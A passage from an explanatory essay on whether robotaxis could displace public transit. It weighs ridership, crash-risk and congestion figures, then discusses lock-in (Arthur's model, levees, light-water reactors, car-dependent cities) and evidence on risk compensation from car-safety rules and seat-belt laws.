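These answers are hypothetical and predate the pandemic, and people may misjudge what they would have done. But the answers fit the ridership data. Ride-hailing probably took a noticeable share of bus riders, though nobody knows the exact share.

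### How far robotaxis could go

Robotaxis could take more riders from public transit because their operators don't have to pay drivers. *On the Interplay between Self-Driving Cars and Public Transportation* (Lanzetti, Schiffer and colleagues, 2021) models this for central Berlin. In the model, robotaxi companies set the fare for each route to maximise profit, while the price of public transport stays at $3.12. Customers choose the option with the lowest total cost, valuing their time at $10 to $17 an hour.

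A customer who values time at $12 an hour and would save 15 minutes by robotaxi gains $3 worth of time, so the company can charge up to $6.12. The average trip is 4.9 kilometres, which costs the company about $1.67 at the assumed $0.34 per kilometre, plus any empty driving. With such margins, a tax of up to 60% on robotaxi revenue does not send customers back to public transport in the model, because the company pays the tax out of its profits and keeps running the same trips.

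With 8,373 robotaxis, matching the number of Berlin taxi licences in 2018, robotaxis and public transport each carry nearly half of all customers. The share served by robotaxis ranges from 7.3% with 1,000 vehicles to 80.2% when the fleet can grow to 23,000. Limiting licences would therefore affect this share far more than taxing fares. Making public transport free cuts a single company's share by about a fifth, but hardly changes the combined share of two competing companies.

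The model bases displacement on price and speed and leaves out crash risk. Replacing the software with low-wage human drivers cuts a single company's share to a quarter. Safety work contributes to displacement mainly by making it possible to remove the driver.

The 80% figure comes from a simplified model of Berlin and is not a forecast. Lanzetti and colleagues hold traffic speed constant however many robotaxis are on the road, so they omit the jams that would make robotaxis less attractive. They also hold the public transport timetable constant, which omits the Mohring effect and makes public transport look more resilient than it may be. Travellers in the model also can't take a robotaxi to the station or choose to stay at home.

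### What robotaxis have done so far

Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of actual robotaxis on transit ridership. In San Francisco, where Waymo was expanding, ridership on the Muni transit system rose by 13.5 million trips in 2024 to 158 million, according to the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Welcomes Autonomous Vehicles To Market Street*. Ridership grew by about 9% but was still only 75% of its 2019 level. A system recovering from the pandemic could easily gain riders overall while losing some to robotaxis.

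The loss would also have been too small to notice. Even if all of Waymo's 13.8 million California trips between August 2023 and December 2025 had been in San Francisco and 30% had replaced a Muni ride, Muni would have lost about 1.7 million trips a year on average, or 1% of its 2024 total. The share would be higher now because most of those trips came late in the period. In Los Angeles, a USC Schaeffer Center survey found that 5% of residents had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the past year, while 28% had used one with a driver.

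Muni's growth rules out a collapse of transit in the first years of robotaxis, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if robotaxis became as common as Uber.

### Deaths per mile, including people outside the vehicle

The economist Ian Savage published a standard comparison in *Comparing the Fatality Risks in United States Transportation Across Modes and Over Time* (2013). The table shows his figures next to more recent ones from USAFacts, converted to the same unit. Both count deaths among people inside the vehicle per billion passenger-miles.

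| Mode | Savage, 2000–2009 | USAFacts, 2023 or 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and light trucks | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Urban transit trains | 0.24 | 1.9 |
| Buses | 0.11 | 0.9 |

Savage's bus figure includes school buses and long-distance coaches, and the two sources probably differ in which deaths they count, so transit did not necessarily become eight times as deadly. By Savage's figures, a bus is about 66 times as safe as a car for the people on board, while by the newer figures it is about six times as safe. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* describes public transport as 95% safer than cars, or 20 times as safe, a figure between the two.

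Neither column includes deaths of pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles. The overall US road death rate includes them and is about 8 per billion passenger-miles, assuming 1.5 people per vehicle. That is about 50% higher than the rate for car occupants alone, though it also includes deaths on motorcycles and in heavy trucks.

Most of the people buses kill are outside the bus, so counting only passenger deaths makes transit look safer than it is. A bus is heavy and hard to stop, but it carries many passengers, which lowers the risk to others per passenger-mile. Suppose that a bus kills 8 people outside it per billion miles, roughly twice the rate for a car. With ten passengers on board, that adds 0.8 deaths per billion passenger-miles to the 0.9 among passengers. The total of 1.7 is about a fifth of the figure for cars.

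If the bus lost two of its ten passengers and kept running, the added risk would rise from 0.8 to 1.0. Displacement can therefore reduce transit use and also raise the harm per use, at least until the agency cuts service.

### A city of 100 trips

The table covers a hypothetical city where people make 100 trips of equal length. A trip by human-driven car causes 1 unit of harm. A robotaxi trip causes 0.18, based on Waymo's crash record, and a transit trip causes 0.05, based on the claim that transit is 95% safer than driving. The last column raises the robotaxi figure to 0.33 to account for the miles robotaxis drive empty.

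| How people travel | Harm | Harm with empty miles |
|---|---|---|
| 80 human-driven cars, 20 transit | 81 | 81 |
| 80 human-driven cars, 20 robotaxis | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| 50 human-driven cars, 50 transit | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 106 robotaxis, no transit | 19 | 35 |
| 80 robotaxis, 20 transit | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| 50 robotaxis, 50 transit | 11.5 | 19.2 |

If the city starts with the mix in the first row, harm rises only when robotaxis attract transit riders and no drivers. The transport writer Zipper warns in Streetsblog NYC's article that robotaxis might replace transit or lead people to take many more car trips. The California survey suggests that robotaxis attract a more mixed group of riders.

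Harm falls sharply, however, once robotaxis replace human drivers on a large scale. A city with only robotaxis and 6% more travel has less than a quarter of its original harm, or less than half if empty miles are included. It is safer than a city that moves half its trips to transit, which would be an extraordinary achievement for most American cities, but leaves humans driving the rest.

The city with half transit and half robotaxis is safer still, with 7.6 fewer units of harm than the all-robotaxi city, though the all-robotaxi city achieves 89% of the possible reduction (74% with empty miles). The gap between the two cities depends on transit being very safe. If a transit trip did 0.2 units of harm, about what the calculation that includes people outside the bus implies, the gap would disappear in the first column but not in the second.

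In terms of crashes alone, then, losing transit would give up a further safety gain but would not undo the gain from safer cars. The stronger objections to losing transit concern street space, congestion, emissions and access to travel.

### Street space and congestion

Thirty buses an hour with 40 passengers each carry 1,200 people. Moving them in robotaxis with 1.5 passengers each would take 800 cars, plus nearly 700 empty ones at Waymo's ratio of empty to occupied miles. Better software could let cars follow each other more closely, but not closely enough to fit nearly 1,500 of them into the space of 30 buses.

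Walker extends this argument to the suburbs. Many low-density areas have manageable traffic on local streets but terrible traffic on their freeways and the roads leading to them. Making the cars driverless would leave the same number of vehicles in the jam. Walker thinks every dense city will have to limit cars of all kinds, by imposing congestion charges or giving more space to buses and bicycles.

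New York has tried a congestion charge. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) compares ridership up to April 2025 with a forecast of ridership without the charge, and finds substantial gains for transit and a smaller fall in total travel. Many people apparently switched to transit instead of staying at home. This is encouraging because it means cities can move riders from cars to transit. But private drivers pay the charge themselves, while a robotaxi company with margins like those in the Berlin model could absorb much of it.

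Automated cars and public transit already compete for street space in San Francisco. The city had removed private cars from much of Market Street, its main thoroughfare, and the San Francisco Bicycle Coalition says buses and streetcars have run 14% faster there since. In 2025 the mayor allowed Waymo onto the street to help revive downtown. The Coalition expects the extra cars to slow transit again. The mayor's announcement described Waymo as a complement to Muni and promised to keep transit reliable.

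Emissions are a weaker objection to robotaxis than to Uber and Lyft. Giller and colleagues cite a state estimate that California's ride-hailing cars emitted about 50% more greenhouse gas per passenger-mile in 2018 than the state's average passenger vehicle, but Waymo's service is electric. Its cars still need to be compared with buses on energy use and manufacturing, and a bus that keeps running after a passenger leaves uses almost as much energy as before.

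### The dispute over New York

New York has not yet legalised commercial robotaxis, so arguments about their effects there rely on forecasts. *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, which the advocacy group Open Plans wrote with researchers at Hunter College, concludes that replacing an Uber or Lyft car with a robotaxi would increase driving and congestion. Parking is scarce, so robotaxis would have to keep moving between passengers. Open Plans calls Waymo's safety record encouraging but wants it compared with that of professional drivers, who it says are safer than ordinary drivers. That is the right comparison for a passenger who would otherwise have taken a taxi.

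The estimated effect of scarce parking is modest. Waymo's cars in California are parked 58% of the time. If scarce parking cut that share to 25% in New York, robotaxis would add about 62,000 vehicle-miles a day, an increase Streetsblog NYC (2026) calls "not massive". Sara Lind of Open Plans told Streetsblog San Francisco (2026) that the report was not meant to condemn the technology. Open Plans and Streetsblog San Francisco have the same parent company. Her larger objection is that robotaxis continue a system built around cars instead of transit, walking and cycling.

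Waymo's policy research manager, Arielle Fleisher, replied in *Waymo Speaks* (2026) that California is a poor guide to New York. In a denser city, the next passenger is usually closer, so cars drive fewer empty miles. Fleisher added that Waymo pays for every empty mile, whereas Uber and Lyft make their drivers pay. At Waymo's request, researchers at two University of California campuses modelled robotaxis that wait at the kerb and found that waiting there cut empty miles by more than 60%.

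With a cut of that size, the 1,200 bus passengers would add fewer than 300 empty cars instead of nearly 700. That is an improvement, but the 800 occupied cars would remain, and someone would still have to give up kerb space. Fleisher is right that cities decide how to use their kerbs, but any space they give to robotaxis is unavailable for a bus lane, a bicycle lane or deliveries.

Both sides agree that robotaxis would do more good by replacing private cars than by replacing transit. Waymo's Anthony Perez said at a New York conference that the company wants to offer an alternative to owning a car. But Streetsblog NYC (2026) points out that Uber and Lyft made the same promise and car ownership did not fall.

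### Paying riders to take the train

Waymo has also encouraged people to combine its service with transit. In a 2024 pilot, it gave riders a $3 credit for trips to or from selected stations (Waymo, 2024). Waymo's *Introducing transit rewards* (2026) announced a broader scheme for the San Francisco Bay Area. Riders who take a Waymo and public transit within two hours of each other and pay for both with the same Visa card receive $2.85, the San Francisco bus fare. The scheme covers 27 transit agencies, and Waymo will lease 40 parking spaces at Caltrain commuter rail stations.

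The reward is credit towards another Waymo ride, so it encourages further use of Waymo at least as much as use of the bus. It also seems to treat a rider who takes a Waymo to the station and then a train the same as one who takes the bus downtown and a Waymo home because it is quicker. The first rider adds a train trip that might not have happened otherwise, while the Waymo ride home may be replacing a bus trip.

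Waymo says that over half its riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix use public transit, but so did the heaviest users of ride-hailing in the California survey. Testing whether the credits help would require comparing the transit use of people who received them with that of similar people who did not.

In *Advocates Skeptical About Waymo's 'Transit Rewards' Program*, Rudick (2026) reports that Cyrus Hall, a San Francisco transit advocate, suspects Waymo wants to give local politicians an excuse not to improve transit. Adina Levin of the advocacy group Seamless Bay Area sees a place for ride-hailing outside central cities, where buses are infrequent and stop early. She had recently taken an Uber for the last two miles of a trip after getting off at the wrong station.

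### People who cannot drive

Apart from crash safety, the best argument for robotaxis is that they let people travel who otherwise could not. A blind person can't drive, and a bus is little use if it doesn't run near home. Brandon Cox, who heads San Francisco's LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, welcomed Waymo on Market Street as a "game-changer" for the organisation's students. LightHouse belongs to Waymo's accessibility network. The California survey gives some idea of the gain, since commuters who mostly used transit said they would not have made 16% of their ride-hailing trips without the service. Counting induced miles only as a harm leaves out the benefit to the people who made those trips.

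Some people who cannot drive cannot use a robotaxi either. According to Streetsblog California, a disability activist claimed in September 2026 that Waymo's launch in Nevada violated accessibility law, and the company said it planned to comply. Price excludes many more people. Hall estimates that a ride to a Caltrain station costs $15 to $20. Two rides a day for 20 working days would cost $600 to $800 a month, compared with $114 by San Francisco bus.

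Cheaper robotaxis would help, but they might still cost more than transit. Walker cites an estimate by the news site Electrek of about $0.66 a mile for a Tesla robotaxi in New York, against $0.34 for transit. He also expects small cities and rural areas to get robotaxis last, because companies want the heavy use that only large cities offer. Robotaxis will therefore compete with the country's busiest transit systems before they reach the places where people who cannot drive have the fewest other ways to travel.

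## Lock-in: why a displaced alternative may not return

If robotaxis put a city's bus service out of business, reviving it can cost much more than keeping it would have, even though buses are easy to buy and the streets are still there. By then, riders have found other ways to travel, and builders have put up homes and shops that are hard to reach without a car.

Suppose that reviving the buses would cost $50 million. If residents get more out of robotaxis than they got out of the buses, robotaxis are merely popular, and the city has lost nothing worth reviving. If the buses would provide $80 million in benefits and the city revives them, switching back is expensive but worthwhile.

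Lock-in means that the buses don't return even though they would be better. They might be worth only $30 million, which is less than reviving them would cost, even if keeping them would have cost $10 million. Or they might be worth the full $80 million, but thousands of riders would share that benefit and none of them can restart a bus line alone.

In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000), the economic historian Paul David uses "lock-in" more broadly, for any stable state that a system can leave only after an outside shock, even if no other state would be better. By his definition, a country where everyone drives on the right is locked in, though it would gain nothing by switching to the left.

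### How an inferior technology can win

Lock-in usually depends on increasing returns, where an option becomes more valuable as more people use it. A bus line has increasing returns because more riders justify more frequent buses. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied what happens when two such technologies compete. The table shows payoffs from one of his examples, which Puffert reproduces in *Path Dependence*.

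| People already using the technology | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 90 | 19 | 31 |

People arrive one at a time, and each picks whichever technology has the higher payoff at that moment. The first person picks A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. By the time the 11th person arrives, A's payoff has risen to 11, while B's is still 4 because nobody has used it. The 91st person gets 19 from A and would still get only 4 from B.

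If payoffs rise after every tenth adopter, 100 people who choose A receive 1,450 in total. If all had chosen B, they would have received 1,750, or 21% more. Nobody chooses foolishly. Choosing B would have required the first 30 people to give up a total of 120 so that the last 60 could gain a total of 420.

The longer a sponsor waits to rescue B, the more it costs. At the start, a sponsor could establish B by paying the first ten adopters slightly more than 6 each and the next ten slightly more than 3, for a total of about 90. Once 50 people have chosen A, doing so costs about 260. A subsidy of 10 per person would then fail, because B's payoff of 4 plus the subsidy is still less than A's payoff of 15. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) warned that policy in such markets is on a "razor-edge", because a small subsidy fails to revive the losing option and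 a large one can drive out the winner.

In another version of the model, half the people naturally prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. With the payoffs Puffert gives, once either technology is more than 20 users ahead, even people who naturally prefer the other one choose it, so chance decides which technology takes over. Arthur suggested that freight might work this way. A well-timed lobbying campaign could shift some traffic from rail to road, which would lower the cost of road freight and attract more customers, while the railways would need repeated subsidies to stay efficient.

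Two technologies can share a market, however, if the gains from wider use level off. City driving eventually gets worse as more people drive, because the streets fill up. Congestion therefore gives transit some protection in dense cities that it lacks where traffic moves freely.

### What safety adds

The same table can show how a safety improvement might lead to a worse result. Suppose A is dangerous at first and the danger lowers each user's payoff by 7, so A's payoff starts at 3 instead of 10. The first person then chooses B, and so does everyone else. If engineers remove the danger before anyone has chosen, everyone chooses A. The first person gains 6 from the engineers' work, but the hundredth receives 19 instead of 31, and the total payoff falls from 1,750 to 1,450.

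This result depends on B having more room to improve than A. If it didn't, the engineers would have done nothing but good.

Outside the model, safety can entrench a technology by removing a reason to replace it. Residents who want fewer cars on their street because drivers keep hitting children lose their best argument when the crashes stop, even if noise and congestion remain. Regulators and the public are also more likely to accept a technology with a good safety record, and people are more willing to build houses or sign long contracts around something they trust. These commitments matter most for lock-in, because buildings stay in place long after people change their minds about the technology.

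### Levees and the houses behind them

Flood protection is a good test because its whole purpose is safety. The American geographer Gilbert White argued from the 1940s onwards that flood walls encourage people to build in places that will eventually flood. Researchers call this the levee effect, after the embankments that hold back rivers.

If a river floods 100 houses once every ten years and does one unit of damage to each, the damage averages 10 units a year. A levee that stops everything except a once-in-a-century flood reduces the average to 1 unit a year. If builders then add 400 houses behind the levee, the average rises to 5. That is half the average before the levee, but the flood that gets through causes 500 units of damage instead of 100. Average damage would exceed its original level only with more than 1,000 houses.

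The lock-in comes from the added houses. Before the levee, returning the land to the river would have meant moving 100 households. Now it would mean moving 500, so the town will probably repair the levee and build it higher instead.

*A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compared US areas that gained levees with areas that had none, and found that new levees raised the rate of housing development by more than 50%. The effect lasted for decades, though it faded. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) combined records of thousands of US levees with about 70 years of land-use data. It found that after a levee went up, urban growth accelerated more on the protected flood plain than in the surrounding county. The county comparison matters because towns often build levees where they already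 expect to grow.

Flood damage has grown too. Knox (2022) reports that US flood losses were 2.5 times as high in the second half of the 20th century as in the first, despite billions of dollars spent on protection. This is weaker evidence, because the country also had far more people and property for floods to damage. Auerswald, Moyle and colleagues (2019), in *Socio-economic and ecological trade-offs of flood management*, identify the main danger as levees that fail or that floods overwhelm.

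Regulation strengthens the effect. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* (2024) explains that US rules on flood insurance and building depend on whether a property lies inside the official 100-year flood plain. A levee that meets federal standards can take land out of that zone, and homeowners there no longer have to buy flood insurance. Without the insurance bill, they lose a reminder that some flood risk remains.

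The people who profit from this construction often don't bear the risk. CapRadio's *Scientists Say Levees Can Increase Flood Risk and Long Term Damage* (2016) describes Natomas, a district of Sacramento where, according to the geologist Nicholas Pinter, the levees were meant to encourage development. Developers took the profits, and residents and taxpayers took on the long-term risk. Pinter does consider levees appropriate for places such as downtown Sacramento, where valuable buildings already stood.

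Levees are the clearest case of safety work creating lock-in, but the process isn't inevitable. Ding, Lin and colleagues suggest that US laws and regulations may have gradually reversed the levee effect. Such rules can stop new building much more easily than they can remove existing houses.

### Light-water reactors

Most of the world's nuclear power plants have light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, however, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

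*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) attributes the dominance of light-water reactors largely to their early adoption and heavy development. The US Navy had developed them for its submarines. The American government then wanted to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear power quickly, for Cold War reasons, and adapting a naval design was the fastest way to do it. The navy's team had the first American civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, running less than four years after breaking ground (*Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, Physics Today). Engineers learned from each light-water plant they built, which made light water the sensible choice for the next one.

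Safety had little to do with the original choice of light-water reactors. The navy needed a reactor that would fit in a submarine, and the government was in a hurry. Safety mattered more later, because regulators learned how to judge light-water reactors and had much less experience with anything else. *Rand reports on fission reactor* (2015) reproduces a summary of a study by the research institute RAND. The summary describes institutional barriers that make it hard for the US nuclear regulator to evaluate other designs and discourage companies from paying for the tests that would show whether those designs are safe.

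Safety work can also cause lock-in because each year of it adds to the evidence that the familiar design is safe. A rival without such a record looks risky even if it would be safer. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light-water reactors kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents.

Nobody knows whether the alternatives would have turned out better, because none of them received as much development as water-cooled reactors. Some have dangers of their own, such as liquid sodium coolant, which burns in air. A displaced design can also still make progress. In December 2023 the US regulator gave Kairos Power a permit to build a small test reactor cooled by molten salt. It was the first US construction permit in more than 50 years for a reactor not cooled by water.

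### Cities built around cars

American cities came to depend on cars when cars were much more dangerous than they are now. Most had torn up their tram tracks before the first federal safety standards for cars. Safety improvements therefore cannot explain how this lock-in began, though they could make it harder to escape.

Puffert explains that David identified three conditions that produce lock-in: parts that have to fit together, gains from using the same system as everyone else, and investments that are costly to undo. Car-dependent suburbs meet all three. Parking is an example of the first. A common American rule requires four parking spaces for every 1,000 square feet of shop. Each space takes up about 330 square feet, including room to manoeuvre, so the car park must be about a third larger than the shop.

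Large car parks and zoning laws that keep shops out of residential areas spread buildings apart, so fewer people live within walking distance of any bus stop. If a line has a quarter as many potential riders, an agency that follows the square-root rule for bus frequency would run half as many buses. Residents who face a long wait buy cars, which increases the demand for parking.

No one can easily leave this arrangement on their own. A shopkeeper who removes the car park loses customers who drive, and a family that sells its car can't reach the shops. Habit and imitation make leaving harder. Mercure, Lam and colleagues (2017) argue in *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* that other people's choices can influence car buyers as much as the features of the cars themselves. Popular types are also easier to find, because a larger industry makes them. The paper's model covers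 choices between vehicles, not between driving and transit, but colleagues who all drive probably influence a commuter in the same way.

Driverless cars could loosen part of this system. A robotaxi can drop off its passenger and leave, so a city that relied on robotaxis would need less parking and could build homes on the land. But the cars' ability to avoid people could also entrench the system by leading cities to keep people off some streets. The planner who wrote in The Conversation points out that people who trust cars to stop for them will walk and cycle wherever they like. A few hundred cyclists riding slowly down the main roads at rush hour could bring traffic to a halt. To keep the cars moving, a city might reserve some streets for driverless vehicles or restrict where people may walk and cycle.

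That is a prediction about politics, and a city could just as well decide to let the cars wait. But robotaxis would do the most lasting damage to transit if cities redesigned their streets and neighbourhoods around them. An agency with enough drivers and vehicles can restore a bus timetable within months, but a new light-rail line in the United States often costs more than $100 million a mile, and a suburb takes decades to rebuild.

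### Is harmful lock-in real?

Some economists doubt that lock-in is a serious problem. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that past choices constrain present ones, but argue that this is rarely a mistake anyone could have corrected. If nobody knew that the other option was better, people chose reasonably with the information they had. If switching would cost more than it would gain, keeping the current option is efficient. The remaining cases are those in which someone knew, or could have known, of a better option that was worth switching to, but the switch didn't happen.

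They argue that such cases should be rare because each gives someone a chance to profit. In the example with technologies A and B, an owner of B could spend 90 to attract the first 20 users and recover the money from later users, who stand to gain much more than 90. Arthur's model excludes this possibility by assuming that nobody owns or promotes either technology.

Liebowitz and Margolis also challenged the best-known examples, including the widespread belief that the VHS video format beat a superior rival, Sony's Betamax, only because it got ahead in the market. Betamax was on sale first, and VHS's larger cassette could record for longer, which buyers wanted. They likewise disputed the claim that the standard QWERTY keyboard had shut out a better layout, Dvorak. Puffert accepts that the dramatic claims for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments, and that retraining typists would probably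 cost more than it would gain.

Puffert's main reply is that people usually can't foresee how a technology will develop, and that the resulting losses matter even if no one was to blame. David adds that the cost of undoing a bad choice is itself a loss that a better choice might have avoided. In the bus example, Liebowitz and Margolis would say, correctly, that the city is right not to spend $50 million to revive a service worth $30 million. But the city is still $20 million worse off than if it had spent $10 million to keep the buses. An economist who looks only at whether to revive the service will miss that loss.

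Puffert also offers a case that nearly meets their standard. British railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons until the mid-20th century. Research by the historian Peter Scott suggests that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and returned about 24% a year to society as a whole. Observers knew about the problem, and the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked the wagons in 1915.

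But mines and other firms owned many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways either to carry them or to compensate their owners. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The old wagons were replaced soon after the government nationalised the railways and the mines. Puffert concedes that the case isn't quite proven, because Scott did not calculate whether the savings would have outweighed the political difficulties of changing the rules earlier.

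City transport resembles the coal wagons more than the video recorders. A company that owned the buses, the streets and the land along them could run a good service at a loss and recover the money through higher rents. Some private railways in Tokyo do something similar by building homes and shops around their stations. In most American cities, though, a transit agency runs the buses, a different department controls the streets, and thousands of people own the land, so no one can collect the profit that is supposed to prevent lock-in. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) acknowledge that less is known about lock-in outside private markets.

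Their objection is still a useful standard for critics of robotaxis. A critic who claims that a city is locked in should name the better alternative, identify who could have chosen it and estimate what switching to it would cost.

### Keeping the alternatives alive

David concludes from these disputes that governments are poor at picking winning technologies, but can keep options open for longer than impatient companies would like, until more is known about how each technology performs. For transport, that means protecting transit before it declines, when protecting it costs least.

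The simplest protection is to guarantee a minimum frequency, so that an initial loss of riders doesn't lead to longer waits and further losses. If a line loses 20% of its riders and fares cover a quarter of its costs, keeping the timetable takes an extra subsidy of about 5% of those costs. A city shouldn't pay for empty buses forever, so the guarantee needs a review date. The guaranteed frequency also has to be high enough to compete. Like a subsidy of 10 for technology B, a guarantee of one bus an hour could fail because most people would still be better off with the other option.

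Bus lanes keep service frequent without requiring more buses, because a bus that avoids traffic finishes its route sooner and can start again. They also keep robotaxis out, however profitable their operators are, whereas the robotaxi companies in the Berlin model could absorb a heavy tax on their fares.

Taking a lane away from cars can reduce overall traffic, the reverse of induced demand. Drivers often object that the traffic will only move to nearby streets. Sally Cairns, Stephen Atkins and Phil Goodwin tested this in *Disappearing Traffic?* (2002) by collecting more than 70 cases of reduced road space from 11 countries. In half of the cases where they could measure the change, traffic across the altered road and its surroundings fell by more than about 11%. Some people changed their route, but others travelled at a different time, combined trips, switched to transit or stopped making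 the journey.

The average fall was about twice as large because traffic dropped sharply in a few places, so it is a poor guide to what a typical city should expect. The cases also varied in quality, and traffic counts can miss drivers who take a long detour. But the evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that every displaced car will move to the next street.

Stockholm gave road pricing a cleaner test than most transport policies get. In January 2006, the city introduced a trial charge for driving into and out of the centre, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. When the trial ended that July, most of the traffic came back. The city restored the charge in 2007, and traffic fell again.

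Public support for the charge also grew, from about a third of residents before the trial to about two thirds within several years. Many had apparently misjudged how they would feel about a city with less traffic until they lived in one, which suggests that a temporary trial can break a deadlock when argument can't. A charge on robotaxis would have to cover every mile driven on busy streets, including miles without passengers, or companies would have little reason to keep their cars from circling between rides.

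## Risk compensation: using a safer system more dangerously

Stockholm's congestion charge limits how much people drive but not how dangerously they drive. Someone whose car has become safer can drive the same distance but follow other cars more closely, brake later or set out in a snowstorm. Unlike extra driving, this risk compensation raises the harm per use, which engineers had set out to lower.

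Harm per mile is the chance of a crash per mile multiplied by the average harm per crash. If seat belts halve a driver's risk of dying in a crash but belted drivers crash 20% more often, deaths among them fall by 40% instead of 50%, so the extra crashes offset 20% of the belts' benefit. A driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so they face the full 20% increase in crashes.

Drivers must compensate for changes in risk to some extent. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), the economist Russell Sobel asks whether people would drive more carefully if their cars had no seat belts and a dagger on the steering wheel pointed at their heart. Nearly everyone would, so the dispute is over how much drivers respond to ordinary safety improvements, which are smaller and harder to notice.

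### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

In the late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of whether these rules had saved lives. He used earlier trends in road deaths, along with incomes and other variables, to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. He found that the actual number of deaths was about the same. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his main conclusion, that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate."

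According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, Peltzman found that deaths among car occupants had fallen while deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists had risen. He tentatively suggested that drivers drove more "intensely" because they were less likely to die in a crash. Hurrying saves time but increases the risk of injury, so drivers have more reason to hurry in a safer car. David Henderson, who wrote the article, traded time for safety when his daughter unbuckled her belt to fetch a book from the back of the car, slowing from at least 65 miles an hour to 55.

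A moderate increase in crashes would be enough to cancel out the lives saved by the rules. Suppose that 75 of every 100 people killed on the roads are in cars, and that the rules cut an occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 20%. If drivers then crashed about 18% more often, occupant deaths would fall from 75 to about 71, other deaths would rise from 25 to about 29, and the total would still be 100.

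But Peltzman's result depends on his estimate of how many people would have died without the rules. Robertson (1977) examined Peltzman's assumptions, model and data in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* and found the conclusions unwarranted. Other critics found errors in the data and showed that the model predicted death rates poorly even for years before the rules. Peltzman's data also ended in 1972, when many older cars without the new equipment were still in use.

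Peltzman was more cautious about whether drivers took more risks than about the death rate. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a monograph from the end of 1975, he described the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking.

### What later studies found

*Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also studied changes over time and found some riskier driving, but the direct benefit of the safety equipment appeared to far outweigh it.

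Seat-belt laws provide a better test, because US states introduced them in different years, so researchers can compare states with and without them. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use reduced deaths, though by much less than the US government had estimated. It found no significant support for risk compensation. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated that analysis with 22 more years of data and found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%.

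If belted drivers were more reckless, we would expect more pedestrians and cyclists to have died. The main estimates by Anderson and colleagues show no such increase, although a few alternative analyses do, including some that give populous states more weight. Researchers in Canada observed drivers directly. When Newfoundland began enforcing a belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%, but drivers did not speed up, follow more closely or run more amber lights than drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Newfoundland drivers slowed down on expressways.

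Estimates of how much seat belts reduce deaths still conflict. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that crash tests and police reports imply a reduction of 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states find about 10%. Police reports cover only people who crashed, so they can show how well a belt protects someone in a crash but not whether wearing it makes a crash more likely. Careful drivers are also more likely to buckle up, which makes belts look more effective than they are.

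Part of the gap arises because a law doesn't get everyone to wear a belt. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45% and a law raises belt use from 50% to 70%, occupant deaths would fall by about 12% with no change in driving. The measured fall was 5% to 9%, so on these assumptions riskier driving could have cancelled at most a little over half of the benefit. Even that is probably an overestimate, because the most reckless drivers are the least likely to obey the law.

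Maheshri and Winston add that US belt use rose from about 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. But Americans drove about 18% more in 2023 than in 2000, so deaths per mile fell by roughly 17%, and belts could have helped much more than the 2% drop implies.

Compensation seems to be stronger for equipment that drivers can feel working. A Munich taxi fleet fitted some of its cabs with antilock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard. Over three years, these cabs crashed slightly more often than otherwise identical cabs without them. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips. Failing to detect a benefit is weaker evidence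 than measuring its absence, but this finding is consistent with the taxi result.

Newer equipment has done better. In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) studied all registered cars and accidents in Texas over nine years, comparing versions of the same model that received driver-assistance systems at different times. These systems reduced the risk of an accident by 11% to 14% and the risk of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. Because the drivers were using their own cars as they pleased, these figures already include the effect of any riskier driving.

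### Racing drivers

Risk compensation is hard to study on ordinary roads because weather, traffic, drivers and cars all vary. These vary much less in stock-car racing. In NASCAR, the main American series, similar cars race on the same tracks, skilled drivers return year after year, and the organisers decide what safety equipment everyone must use.

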